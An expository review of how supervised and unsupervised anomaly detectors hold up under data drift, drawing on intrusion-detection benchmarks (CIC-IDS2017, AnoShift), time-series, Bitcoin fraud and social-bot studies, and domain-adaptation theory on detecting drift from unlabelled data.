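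The two benign-only detectors look much better by ROC-AUC, averaging 88% for the isolation forest and 90% for the autoencoder. The autoencoder ranks a random DDoS flow above a random benign one 96% of the time, but it detects only 0.6% of DDoS flows because the most unusual 1% of benign flows score higher than nearly all the attacks. Sommer and Paxson described this problem. An operator who could tolerate more false alarms would catch more attacks, which may explain much of the difference between these results and Xu and Liu's.

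ROC-AUC hides differences between supervised classifiers as well. On held-out families, it averages 96.3% for the random forest and 96.6% for XGBoost, but the random forest detects almost twice as many attacks at the 1% threshold.

Zaro also trained the two tree-based classifiers to name each known family, and flagged every flow unless they confidently recognized it as benign. The random forest's mean detection of held-out families fell to 67.0%, and XGBoost's rose to 52.7%. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the small botnet family.

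As a check on the random split, Zaro trained three of the supervised classifiers on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested them on the latest 30%. Mean detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. The false positive rate rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Zaro does not report results from this check for the two benign-only detectors. The split is also only partly ordered by time, because dividing each family separately leaves some training flows later than some test flows.

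The supervised classifiers did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a separate traffic dataset. The random forest detected 83.3% of attacks from held-out families, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. The two tree-based classifiers mainly missed port scans and web attacks. This test again left out the benign-only detectors, so the direct comparison between supervised and unsupervised methods is limited to one dataset and two fairly simple unsupervised methods.

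### Learning from known attacks without modelling them

CLAD, a method from Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, uses labelled attacks to learn a better description of benign traffic. A neural network turns each flow into a vector z of length 1. The distance between two vectors is d(z, z′) = (1 − z·z′)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For each benign flow i, training tries to make this quantity small:

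$$\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{j\in B_i} d(z_i,z_j)^2 + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\bigl(1-d(z_i,z_k)\bigr)^2$$

Here B_i is the set of other benign flows in the current batch of training data, and M is the set of attacks. The first term pulls benign flows together, and the second pushes attacks away from them. No term trains the network to represent what attacks have in common. A new flow's score depends only on how far its direction is from the average benign direction.

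Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAD on Lycos2017, another corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. They trained on eleven attack types and withheld Heartbleed, which makes a server leak data from its memory, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form. The table compares CLAD with two supervised baselines and three detectors trained only on benign traffic. A Siamese network learns whether two flows belong to the same class. DUAD and DAE-LR are autoencoder variants.

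| Detector | ROC-AUC, known attacks | ROC-AUC, Heartbleed | ROC-AUC, SQL injection | False positives at 95% detection, known attacks | Same, Heartbleed | Same, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 99.99% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Supervised neural network | 99.96% | 7.2% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Siamese network | 99.9% | 69.2% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 32.6% | 0.7% |
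| DUAD | 93.5% | 98.7% | 88.4% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| DAE-LR | 91.1% | 99.98% | 77.8% | 21.4% | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| Isolation forest | 76.8% | 95.5% | 72.2% | 58.6% | 11.0% | 65.8% |

CLAD is the only detector in the table that does well on both withheld types. Its average ROC-AUC on them is 99.7%, compared with 93.6% for DUAD, the best of the benign-only detectors, and 53.4% for the supervised neural network. To catch 95% of these attacks, it flags 0.5% of benign traffic on average, while DUAD flags 12% and the supervised neural network 50%.

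Wilkie and colleagues conclude that benign-only detectors generally beat supervised classifiers on new attacks, but the two attack types they withheld from training gave opposite results. On Heartbleed, the supervised neural network nearly always ranked attacks as less suspicious than benign traffic, like the classifier in the one-dimensional example. On SQL injection, the same network beat every benign-only detector by a wide margin. The training data still included two other kinds of web attack, which probably helped, but it included nothing closely resembling Heartbleed.

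Both types are also very small, with 11 Heartbleed flows and 21 SQL injection flows in the original CIC-IDS2017, so even 20 training runs give little evidence about other new attacks. In a separate experiment with different withheld types, the new attacks lay much closer to benign traffic than to known attacks. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average distance from the benign direction was 0.04, compared with 0.004 for benign flows and 1.92 for known attacks. A modest change in benign traffic might close the gap between benign flows and new attacks.

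*UNAD+* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. Alzubi and Stahl trained 50 local outlier factor detectors and 50 isolation forests on benign traffic from the first day of CIC-IDS2017 and had them vote. This ensemble detected 81% of attacks but flagged 11.3% of benign flows. A supervised random forest then reduced the false positive rate to 0.18%. But the random forest learned from flows that the ensemble had classified correctly, and selecting those flows requires their true labels. The low false positive rate therefore doesn't show how well the system would perform before anyone had labelled the new attacks.

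### Why a held-out family is only a partial test of drift

Removing an attack family from training makes that family new at test time but leaves the benign data unchanged. Zaro regards this as a strength because it isolates the effect of a new attack from changes in the network. But it also means the test excludes normality shift, a change in the benign data themselves, which threatens density-based detectors more than other kinds of drift and can be large over several years.

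Withholding an attack family from training doesn't reproduce gradual changes in known attacks. In CIC-IDS2017, the withheld attacks come from the same week and the same network as the training data. A new attack several years later may differ from the training attacks in ways that none of the withheld families do.

In another respect the test is harder on supervised classifiers than real use would be, because every attack in it is new. In the Windows data described earlier, new families made up at most 18% of a month's malware. If 18% of network attacks came from new families and detection rates matched Zaro's averages, the random forest would detect about 96% of all attacks, XGBoost 89% and the FT-Transformer 86%. The isolation forest would still detect about 10%, since it treats known and new attacks the same way.

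## Supervised and unsupervised detectors compared on the same time-ordered data

Training both kinds of detector on old data and testing them on the same later data is a fuller test of drift than withholding an attack family, because either class may have changed in the later data. The most informative example is AnoShift, a 2022 benchmark by Dragoi and colleagues that spans ten years and includes 11 unsupervised detectors and six supervised classifiers.

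### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

The data come from Kyoto-2006+, a record of connections to 348 honeypots at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. A honeypot is a decoy computer that runs ordinary services to attract attackers. It never starts a connection, so nearly everything it receives is unsolicited and counts as malicious. The benign traffic comes from a separate machine that ran a mail server and a DNS server, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

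Dragoi and colleagues trained every detector on traffic from 2006 to 2010. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on other traffic from those years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015. The unsupervised detectors learned only from benign traffic, while the supervised classifiers also learned from labelled attacks. The table gives ROC-AUC for most of the detectors. COPOD scores an input by how extreme its feature values are relative to the training data.

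| Detector | Type | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Supervised | 99.8% | 98.6% | 38.7% |
| Random forest | Supervised | 95.8% | 94.6% | 46.2% |
| Support vector machine | Supervised | 90.0% | 88.7% | 55.9% |
| Deep SVDD | Unsupervised | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Local outlier factor | Unsupervised | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | Unsupervised | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
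| COPOD | Unsupervised | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |
| Masked prediction | Unsupervised | 84.5% | 86.1% | 28.2% |
| Autoencoder | Unsupervised | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Mean of all six | Supervised | 96.6% | 95.3% | 42.5% |
| Mean of all 11 | Unsupervised | 82.2% | 63.5% | 35.8% |

In the first three years after training, the supervised classifiers lost 1.3 points on average, while the unsupervised detectors lost 18.7. Even the weakest supervised classifier, the support vector machine, beat every unsupervised detector on the 2011–2013 data.

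Nearly every detector failed on the data from 2014 and 2015. XGBoost ranked a random attack above a random benign connection only 39% of the time, and the isolation forest did so 27% of the time. Reversing these rankings would make them useful again, but an operator would need recent labels to know that they had flipped.

Over the whole period, the unsupervised detectors lost an average of 46 points, compared with 54 for the supervised ones, but they started 14 points lower and were still 7 points lower at the end. One of them, SO-GAAL, lost only one point because it scored about 50% in every period, much like a coin toss.

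Dragoi and colleagues describe a large and consistent gap between supervised and unsupervised detectors, but they measure it only against their masked-prediction detector. In 2014–2015, the best supervised classifier leads that detector by 28 points. It leads COPOD, which performed no better than chance, by only 5.5 points.

ROC-AUC understates how well the support vector machine could still identify benign traffic in 2014–2015. Its average precision on that task was 65%, while no unsupervised detector exceeded 15%. Guessing would have scored roughly 14%, judging by the detectors whose ROC-AUC was near 50%. The support vector machine therefore still identified part of the benign traffic reliably, although it ranked the rest badly.

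### The collapse in 2014

The decline was more sudden than the averages make it look. On samples from each year, the masked-prediction detector scored 88% in 2011 and 2012, 82% in 2013, 22% in 2014 and 37% in 2015, so most of the drop came between 2013 and 2014.

Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one root cause is the rise in DNS traffic from 4% of connections in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also measured the distance between sets of connections from different years as how much one set would have to change to match the other. The benign traffic used in training was far from the benign traffic of 2014 and 2015 but close to the attacks from those years.

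These findings are consistent with each other if many of the new DNS connections were attacks, which seems likely because only about a tenth of the traffic in the whole dataset is benign. The machine that supplied the benign traffic ran a DNS service, so a detector trained on that traffic could easily have learned that DNS connections were normal. A supervised classifier would have learned the same thing if few attacks before 2011 used DNS. Both kinds of detector would then rank the new DNS attacks as safe because they resemble earlier benign traffic.

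The 2014–2015 results therefore mostly reflect one event. A different kind of change might have degraded only one type of detector, as in the one-dimensional example.

### How far the Kyoto results generalize

Benign traffic in Kyoto-2006+ has unusually little variety. An office network carries many people's browsing, backups and software updates, so a change in one service would probably not dominate its traffic as DNS did here. But more varied benign traffic would also make attacks harder for a density-based detector to pick out, so it isn't clear which kind of detector the lack of variety favours.

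Attacks make up 89.5% of the dataset, though they are usually rare in network traffic. This doesn't affect ROC-AUC directly, and the detectors trained only on benign traffic don't rely on attacks being rare. But precision would be far lower on an ordinary network. Some labels are also uncertain because they come from security products and the history of particular addresses. Dragoi and colleagues warn that the dataset may undercount attacks.

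Feature encoding matters more for this comparison because it changes what a density-based detector flags as unusual. With the original numbers in place of categories, the isolation forest scored 95.1% on 2011–2013, better than the supervised random forest. On 2014–2015, ECOD, a close relative of COPOD, scored 60.8% and COPOD scored 60.1%, compared with 55.9% for the best supervised classifier. ECOD lost 19 points over the whole period, far fewer than any supervised classifier.

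This is the best support in AnoShift for the idea that unsupervised detectors withstand drift, but it is weak because Dragoi and colleagues don't report how the supervised classifiers perform with the original numbers. A detector that puts 39% of pairs in the wrong order would also be of little use. The other three detectors they ran both ways stayed at or below 51% on 2014–2015.

The measured losses also depend on the choice of dataset. Dragoi and colleagues looked for data that changed over time and left existing detectors room to improve. They rejected many candidates, including several collections of system logs on which they ran an unsupervised log detector. On one collection covering 244 days, the detector scored 72% in the training period, 72% soon afterwards and 76% later. On another covering 570 days, it scored 80%, 67% and 72%. Because AnoShift was selected in this way, its losses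 show how bad drift can get and should not be read as typical.

### Training on successive years

Dragoi and colleagues also tried to make the masked-prediction detector more robust by changing how they trained it on successive years of benign traffic. The simplest method pooled all the years and trained one model from scratch. Fine-tuning continued training the 2006 model on each new year. Distillation trained a new model for each year both to predict hidden features in that year's traffic and to match the predictions of the previous year's model. The new model can thus keep some of what the old one learned without access to the old data.

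| Training years | Method | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | Pooled | 89.9% | 86.6% | 81.9% | 21.2% | 34.1% | 62.7% |
| 2006–2010 | Fine-tuned | 89.9% | 89.1% | 84.1% | 20.6% | 30.0% | 62.7% |
| 2006–2010 | Distilled | 90.3% | 91.5% | 86.0% | 23.1% | 39.7% | 66.1% |
| 2006–2007 | Pooled | 89.0% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 28.6% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| 2006–2007 | Distilled | 83.7% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 43.7% | 59.9% | 75.4% |

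After five years of training data, distillation raised the mean by 3.4 points over pooling. It did not prevent the collapse in 2014.

The number of training years made a bigger difference. Unexpectedly, models trained only on data through 2007 did better on average than models also trained on the next three years. With distillation, the gap was 9 points. Fresh benign data can thus make a density-based detector worse at recognizing attacks, possibly because each extra year of benign traffic widened the range of connections that the model classified as normal, and later attacks fell inside it.

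### A simple supervised baseline for time series

Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared supervised and unsupervised detectors on five time-series datasets, including records from servers and water systems. They split each recording in half by date and tested every detector on the later half. The supervised classifiers trained on the labeled earlier half. Nine unsupervised detectors trained on a separate recording that contained only normal data.

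The researchers' own supervised classifier, STAND, is a small neural network that takes a window of measurements and estimates the probability that each moment in it is anomalous. They kept it simple to compare the benefit of labels with that of a more elaborate design.

The main score is the mean of six measures, including F1 and ROC-AUC. The table shows STAND and the strongest unsupervised detectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) detects measurements that break the usual correlations.

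| Detector | Labels | Mean of six measures | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAND | Yes | 54.7 | 80.9% |
| STAND, past data only | Yes | 50.5 | 80.6% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | No | 47.1 | 82.8% |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | No | 46.3 | 84.9% |
| PCA | No | 44.3 | 81.5% |
| STAND's network, trained to reconstruct data | No | 33.8 | 61.2% |
| Random guessing | No | 25.8 | 51.2% |

The nine detectors trained on normal data have an average score of 39.3, and STAND's mean score is 39% higher. However, the nine include a detector that scored 18.2, well below random guessing. STAND leads the best unsupervised detector by 7.6 points, or 16%.

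Much of STAND's lead comes from two measures that members of the same team had proposed in earlier papers. One rewards confident and consistent predictions, and the other rewards locating an anomaly precisely. Without those two measures, STAND averages 57.8 and the convolutional network 56.0. On ROC-AUC alone, four unsupervised detectors beat STAND.

The main version of STAND also has the advantage of reading each window in both directions, so it classifies each moment partly from later data that a live detector would not have. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested a version that reads only forwards, and its mean score was 50.5. That may be too high, because on two of the five datasets the published results for the two versions are identical in every measure, which looks like a copying error. On the other three, reading only forwards lowered the score by 7 points. If the drop were the same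 on all five, the forward-only version would score about 47.7, practically the same as the best unsupervised detector.

Conventional supervised classifiers, however, probably did better than the paper reports. Its average across five of them is 43.7, slightly below PCA, but the averages it lists for these classifiers don't match its results for the individual datasets. Recalculating from those results gives about 51 for both random forest and extra trees, a similar method. The recalculated ROC-AUC for extra trees is 87%, higher than that of every unsupervised detector.

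The clearest evidence that labels help comes from a comparison that changes only the training objective. Zhong and colleagues trained STAND's network without labels, as an autoencoder that reconstructs its input. Its ROC-AUC was 61%, compared with 81% when trained with labels. They repeated the comparison with two other network designs, and labels raised ROC-AUC by 15 and 20 points.

A few labels were not always enough for the supervised detector to beat the unsupervised one. On the server data, STAND had a mean score of 39.9 when trained on 12 labelled anomalies, below PCA's 44.2. With 35 labelled anomalies, STAND scored 47.9 and PCA scored 46.3. Zhong and colleagues put the break-even point at five to seven anomalies, but they base this largely on their own confidence measure.

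They also show one anomaly unlike anything in the labelled data, a sharp drop in the level of a water tank. STAND missed it, as one would expect, but so did the unsupervised detectors plotted alongside STAND.

These tests are properly ordered in time, but they probably contain much less drift than AnoShift. According to Dragoi and colleagues, two of the water datasets cover 11 and 16 days, and the server data covers 147 days. STAND's results are therefore better evidence of how much labels help soon after training than of how a classifier degrades over time.

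### An artificial shift in network flows

A researcher without years of data can alter the test data instead. Ray (2026), in *INTACT*, sorted 2.8 million network flows by time, trained on the earliest 60% and tested on the latest 20%. Ray then made two more versions of the test set, one with the duration of every flow doubled and one with it tripled.

The task was to detect policy violations, not attacks. A flow counted as a violation if it lasted longer than 95% of the benign flows in the training data. Every detector received duration as one of its seven features, so a supervised classifier only had to find a cutoff on that feature. INTACT, Ray's supervised neural network, had a ROC-AUC of 100% before the change. It also receives the policy limit as an input, but that limit was the same for every flow here, so it could not help.

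| Detector | ROC-AUC, original | ROC-AUC, tripled | F1, original | F1, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT | 100% | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.39 |
| Isolation forest | 96.3% | 95.3% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Deep SVDD | 95.8% | 97.6% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Linear autoencoder | 93.5% | 99.9% | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Two of the unsupervised detectors improved in ROC-AUC and overtook INTACT. INTACT still had the highest F1, although its F1 fell far more than the others'.

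Both results are weak evidence about real drift. Ray kept the old labels after tripling the durations, so a flow that originally lasted half the limit now exceeds it but is still labelled normal, and a detector that applied the rule correctly would be marked wrong. Tripling also moves long flows much further from the training data than short ones, which makes violations easier for an autoencoder to detect. Ray left the other features, such as packets per second, unchanged, although a flow can't last three times as long with the same number of packets at the same rate.

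### Fraud

People also argue for unsupervised detection of fraud. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) points out that a new type of fraud goes unnoticed until someone labels examples of it. The survey also reports a recommendation to use unlabelled data because fraudsters try to make their transactions look legitimate. The point about delay is sound. But if fraudsters succeed, their transactions won't be unusual, and a density-based detector will miss them too.

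*Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Lorenz, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compares both kinds of detector on the same time-ordered data. The data come from Elliptic, a company that traces crime in cryptocurrencies, and contain 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 consecutive periods. Elliptic labelled 2% of them illicit (payments to scams, for example) and 21% licit. The researchers trained on labelled transactions from the first 34 periods and tested on those from the last 15.

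A random forest had an F1 score of 0.83 and XGBoost 0.76. Lorenz and colleagues compared the random forest with seven unsupervised detectors by making all eight flag the same share of the test transactions. The table gives F1 scores for five of them.

| Detector | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 15% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (supervised) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
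| Local outlier factor | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Isolation forest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The random forest's score falls from left to right because it has to flag more transactions than are illicit. Picking 20% of transactions at random would have scored about 0.1, so the isolation forest did much worse than chance. Illicit transactions looked more ordinary than licit ones. The researchers' plot of the test data showed illicit transactions inside clusters of licit ones, and most of the outliers were licit.

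Lorenz and colleagues note that earlier studies of money laundering found unsupervised detectors effective. Many of those studies used artificial crimes designed to stand out.

The test period also includes a sudden change, the shutdown of an illegal online market in period 43, after which the supervised classifiers did much worse. The paper doesn't give the unsupervised detectors' scores for each period, so it can't show which kind lost more accuracy, though the unsupervised detectors had little to lose.

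This comparison is biased towards supervised classifiers because it leaves out the 77% of transactions that Elliptic did not label. The test includes only illicit transactions that Elliptic could identify, so kinds of crime that nobody had recognized would be missing. It also uses a single dataset, and the researchers ran the detectors with default settings. Even so, the gap is very large, and a random forest trained on just 200 randomly chosen labelled transactions closed most of it, scoring 0.74.

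*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports similar experience in industry, where supervised models often beat purely unsupervised ones. Their advantage is greatest on fraud that continues an attack already under way when the model was trained. Fraudsters also retry old methods from time to time to see whether the system still detects them, and a classifier that retains those patterns would catch them.

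### Social bots

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) describes a supervised classifier built to catch social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) that were evolving to escape detection. It worked on the bots of its time but failed on a new wave that spread from about 2016.

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied such newer bots on Twitter. One group of almost 1,000 accounts promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. The accounts used stolen photos, had thousands of followers and posted a few harmless messages a day. Whenever the candidate posted, they all reposted the message within minutes.

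Twitter had suspended 99% of a group of crude bots that posted scam links and 73% of a batch of fake followers that the researchers had bought. It had suspended less than 5% of the accounts in each of three groups of newer bots, including the one in Rome. Account age doesn't explain the difference, since the scam bots' accounts were younger than most of the newer bots' accounts. Cresci and colleagues found that paid human raters and published detection tools also failed to identify the newer bots accurately.

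Supervised classifiers also generalized poorly in tests on withheld types of bot. In *LOBO* (2018), a classifier trained on more than 200,000 data points reached over 97% accuracy on familiar types but did badly on types it had not seen. This test has the same design and limitations as the tests that withhold attack families in network traffic.

Many researchers responded by turning to unsupervised methods, but these work differently from the density-based detectors in AnoShift. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) explains that the unsupervised methods usually calculate how similar accounts are, for example in their posting times or shared links, and group the most similar ones. The accounts in Rome were identifiable because they behaved too much alike. A detector that flags isolated points could easily miss them, because a thousand nearly identical accounts form a dense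 cluster.

So when these methods succeed, that is stronger evidence for using coordination as a clue than for unsupervised learning in general. A supervised classifier could use the same clue if its features described groups of accounts. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) explains that supervised methods miss coordinated bots partly because each account may look innocent when examined alone.

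Tests on these bots may also overstate how well methods that look for coordination work, because Cresci and colleagues labelled the bots by comparing every account with the others and looking for shared behaviour. Bots that acted independently would have been harder to label. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that methods that look for coordination can be very precise in specific cases but tend to perform poorly in other settings.

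The unsupervised methods also had the benefit of hindsight. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes progress as reactive, with researchers designing new methods after they notice a type of bot that existing ones miss. A method designed after researchers had seen coordinated bots should do well on them. To show that it withstands drift better than a classifier, researchers would have to freeze both and test them on the next wave of bots.

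## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about drift

Unlabelled data cost almost nothing to collect. A mail server, for example, keeps recording emails long after people have stopped labelling them. A detector can sometimes notice drift, or even correct for it, from those emails alone, but only under an assumption about how the new labels relate to the old ones, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

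### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose an operator has labelled data up to 1 January and only unlabelled inputs after that. The distribution of inputs, P(X), is the same before and after. In world A, the labels also stay the same. In world B, they swap on 1 January, so everything benign becomes malicious and vice versa.

The operator sees exactly the same data in both worlds. Any method that uses only those data must therefore behave the same way in both, or, if it involves chance, produce each result with the same probability. Say it produces a classifier h for the new inputs. For every input, h is right in one world and wrong in the other, so

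$$\text{error}_A(h) + \text{error}_B(h) = 1$$

A classifier with a 2% error rate in world A has a 98% error rate in world B, and no method can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of P(X), which is the same in both worlds. For the same reason, a method that raises a drift alarm 90% of the time in world B also raises one 90% of the time in world A, where nothing has changed.

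A complete swap is unrealistic, but the argument also works for a partial one. If the labels swap for only 4% of inputs, any method misclassifies at least 2% of all inputs in at least one of the two worlds.

Google's decision to count click fraud as harmful was a partial change of this kind. Such a change can also happen without a new definition. For example, a contractor's script might copy files from a company server every night and keep running after the contract ends on 30 June. The account, the connection times and the number of files stay the same, but copying that was authorized in June is theft in July. A detector that received the contract's end date as a feature could distinguish the two cases. The limit depends on the detector's features, so adding a feature may help where a better algorithm can't.

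*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change their fraud patterns while preserving P(X). Preserving it exactly would be hard, but attacks are often so rare that the change in P(X) is difficult to detect. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, and all the fraud moves into a category that used to hold 10% of purchases. The category's share rises to about 10.1%. If the operator compares two samples of 10,000 purchases, chance alone typically changes the share by about 0.4 percentage points, four times the change caused by the fraud. With a million purchases in each sample, the change caused by the fraud would be just detectable.

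Many real changes do show up in unlabelled data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that when the members of a class start to look different, P(X) often also changes. The malware that drifted towards benign apps in the Drebin tests is an example.

### A bound on the error after drift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Let H be the set of rules that a training method can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. For every rule h in H,

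$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

Here ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the rule's error rates on old and new data.

The distance d compares the old inputs with the new ones. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules.

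The remaining term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_old + ε_new that any single rule in H can reach. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both old and new data.

The bound follows from three inequalities. If h* is the best joint rule, the error of h on new data is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on old data plus d/2. Their disagreement rate on old data is at most the sum of their errors on old data.

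Old labelled data is enough to estimate ε_old, and d can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier on an equal mix of old and new inputs to tell which period each came from. If the best such classifier has error rate e, then d/2 = 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50% means the classifier can't tell the periods apart, so d is zero, while an error rate of 30% gives d/2 = 0.4. Strictly, this classifier has to come from a set that contains every region where two rules in H disagree. The choice of H therefore affects the result, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows two samples that a linear classifier can't separate but a curved boundary separates fairly well.

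Estimating λ requires new labels. When all the labels swap, d is zero but λ is 1, because any rule that is right about an input before the swap is wrong about it afterwards. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%.

In the one-dimensional example, half of the inputs are benign and follow N(0,1), and half are attacks that move from N(4,1) to N(−4,1). The rule "flag everything above 2" has an error rate of 2.3% before the attacks move. Let H contain every rule that flags inputs above one threshold, below another, or both. Then d/2 is 0.50 and λ is 0.064, and adding them to the original error rate gives a bound of 59%. The actual error rate after the move is 51%, because the rule misses almost all the attacks.

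Now suppose the inputs at −4 are new office software and the attacks have stopped. The inputs are the same, so d doesn't change, but the rule's error rate falls to 1.1%. A large distance shows that the classifier could be failing, but we need labels to find out whether it is.

The bound is more useful for understanding drift than for calculating a figure. With finite samples, the theorem adds a term that grows with the complexity of H. For a linear classifier with Drebin's 465,608 features, an operator would need roughly 300 million apps from each period just to bring that term below 1.

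### When unlabelled data help

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the drift leave just one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. Two common assumptions meet this condition, but they can give different answers.

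Suppose that half of a company's emails last year were phishing, and that 90% of phishing emails and 20% of legitimate ones contained a link. A filter that flagged every email with a link misclassified 15% of all emails. This year, the share of emails with a link falls from 55% to 34%.

Suppose 34% of the emails reaching a phishing filter now contain a link, up or down from before. If P(Y|X) is fixed, an email with a link is as likely to be phishing as it was, and the operator can estimate the new error rate by weighting each old email by p_new(x)/p_old(x), which makes the old data resemble the new. If P(X|Y) is fixed instead, phishing and legitimate emails each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. When 90% of phishing emails and 20% of legitimate ones contain a link, the new share of phishing, π, follows from 0.34 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π), which gives π = 0.2.

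| | Phishing share | Filter's error rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% | 15% | 82% |
| This year, if P(Y\|X) is fixed | 35% | 13.5% | 82% |
| This year, if P(X\|Y) is fixed | 20% | 18% | 53% |

The filter has either improved or got worse, and the unlabelled emails fit both possibilities equally well. An operator who knew that a large spam network had just shut down would have reason to prefer the second assumption, but that knowledge doesn't come from the emails' features.

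Even if P(Y|X) stays fixed, a classifier that fits the old data is not guaranteed to work on the new data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which old and new inputs alternate along a line, very close together, with all the old ones in one class and all the new ones in the other. No input changes its label, and the two sets of inputs are almost the same by the distance above, yet a threshold that fits the old data perfectly is wrong about practically all the new data. A fixed P(Y|X) helps only where new inputs coincide with old ones, which is rare for apps described by hundreds of thousands of features, or where labels change little between neighbouring inputs.

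The same paper constructs pairs of problems that look identical without new labels, but reweighting greatly reduces the error in one problem and greatly increases it in the other.

Clusters can show which class unlabelled inputs belong to if they stay apart and move slowly. Suppose benign inputs at 0 and attacks at 4 both move up by 0.25 a month. After a year they are at 3 and 7, and a threshold frozen at 2 flags 84% of benign inputs. An operator who checked every month could follow both clusters and move the threshold to 5 without any new labels. But if the operator doesn't check until the clusters are at 4 and 8, the inputs at 4 could be benign ones that moved or attacks that didn't. A new cluster can't be traced back to an old one.

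Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate a classifier's accuracy. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the classifier's known error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is then their estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of drift. When attacks move from 4 to −4, for example, the classifier labels them benign with high confidence, so the estimated error rate is about 1% when the true rate is 51%.

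### How drift detectors compare two windows

An unsupervised drift detector looks for a change in the input distribution, whereas the detectors in earlier sections look for individual attacks. It usually compares a reference window, such as the training data, with a window of recent inputs. It summarizes each window, measures the difference between the summaries, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can estimate how large a difference chance would produce by shuffling the inputs between the two windows many times and recalculating the difference each time.

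The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two windows of inputs, one feature at a time. For every value, it calculates the share of inputs at or below that value in each window, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. If a feature's distribution moves from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), the true gap is 20 percentage points. With 250 inputs in each window and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold for detecting a change is an observed gap of about 12 points, so the test will usually detect this one. With 50 inputs in each window, the threshold is about 27 points, and the test will often miss the change.

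Testing features separately misses changes that affect only how features relate to each other. It also produces many false alarms unless someone corrects for the number of tests. Testing a thousand features, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, produces ten false alarms on average when nothing has changed.

Other drift detectors compare whole inputs. One, D3, trains a classifier to tell the two windows apart, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues do to estimate their distance. Kernel methods check whether inputs are more similar to others in their own window than to those in the other window.

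A seemingly simpler way to detect drift is to track the average score of a density-based attack detector and raise an alarm when it rises. Hinder and colleagues tested this idea on artificial streams of 750 inputs with five features, running each setting 500 times. One stream drew two features from a square that suddenly moved along its diagonal, and the other three were noise. They compared methods designed for drift with five kinds of outlier or density score, including the local outlier factor, isolation forests and one-class support vector machines.

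The square moved by a distance of 0.125 by default, but the outlier and density scores detected such weak drift so poorly that the researchers raised the distance to 0.5 for them. They advise against using these scores to monitor for drift. The streams were simple and the scores had only 100 inputs to learn from, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real systems. But averaging a score can hide drift in real systems too, because it reduces the whole distribution to one number, which can stay the same while the data move. For example, if the score is x², its average is 1 both for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and for one with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8.

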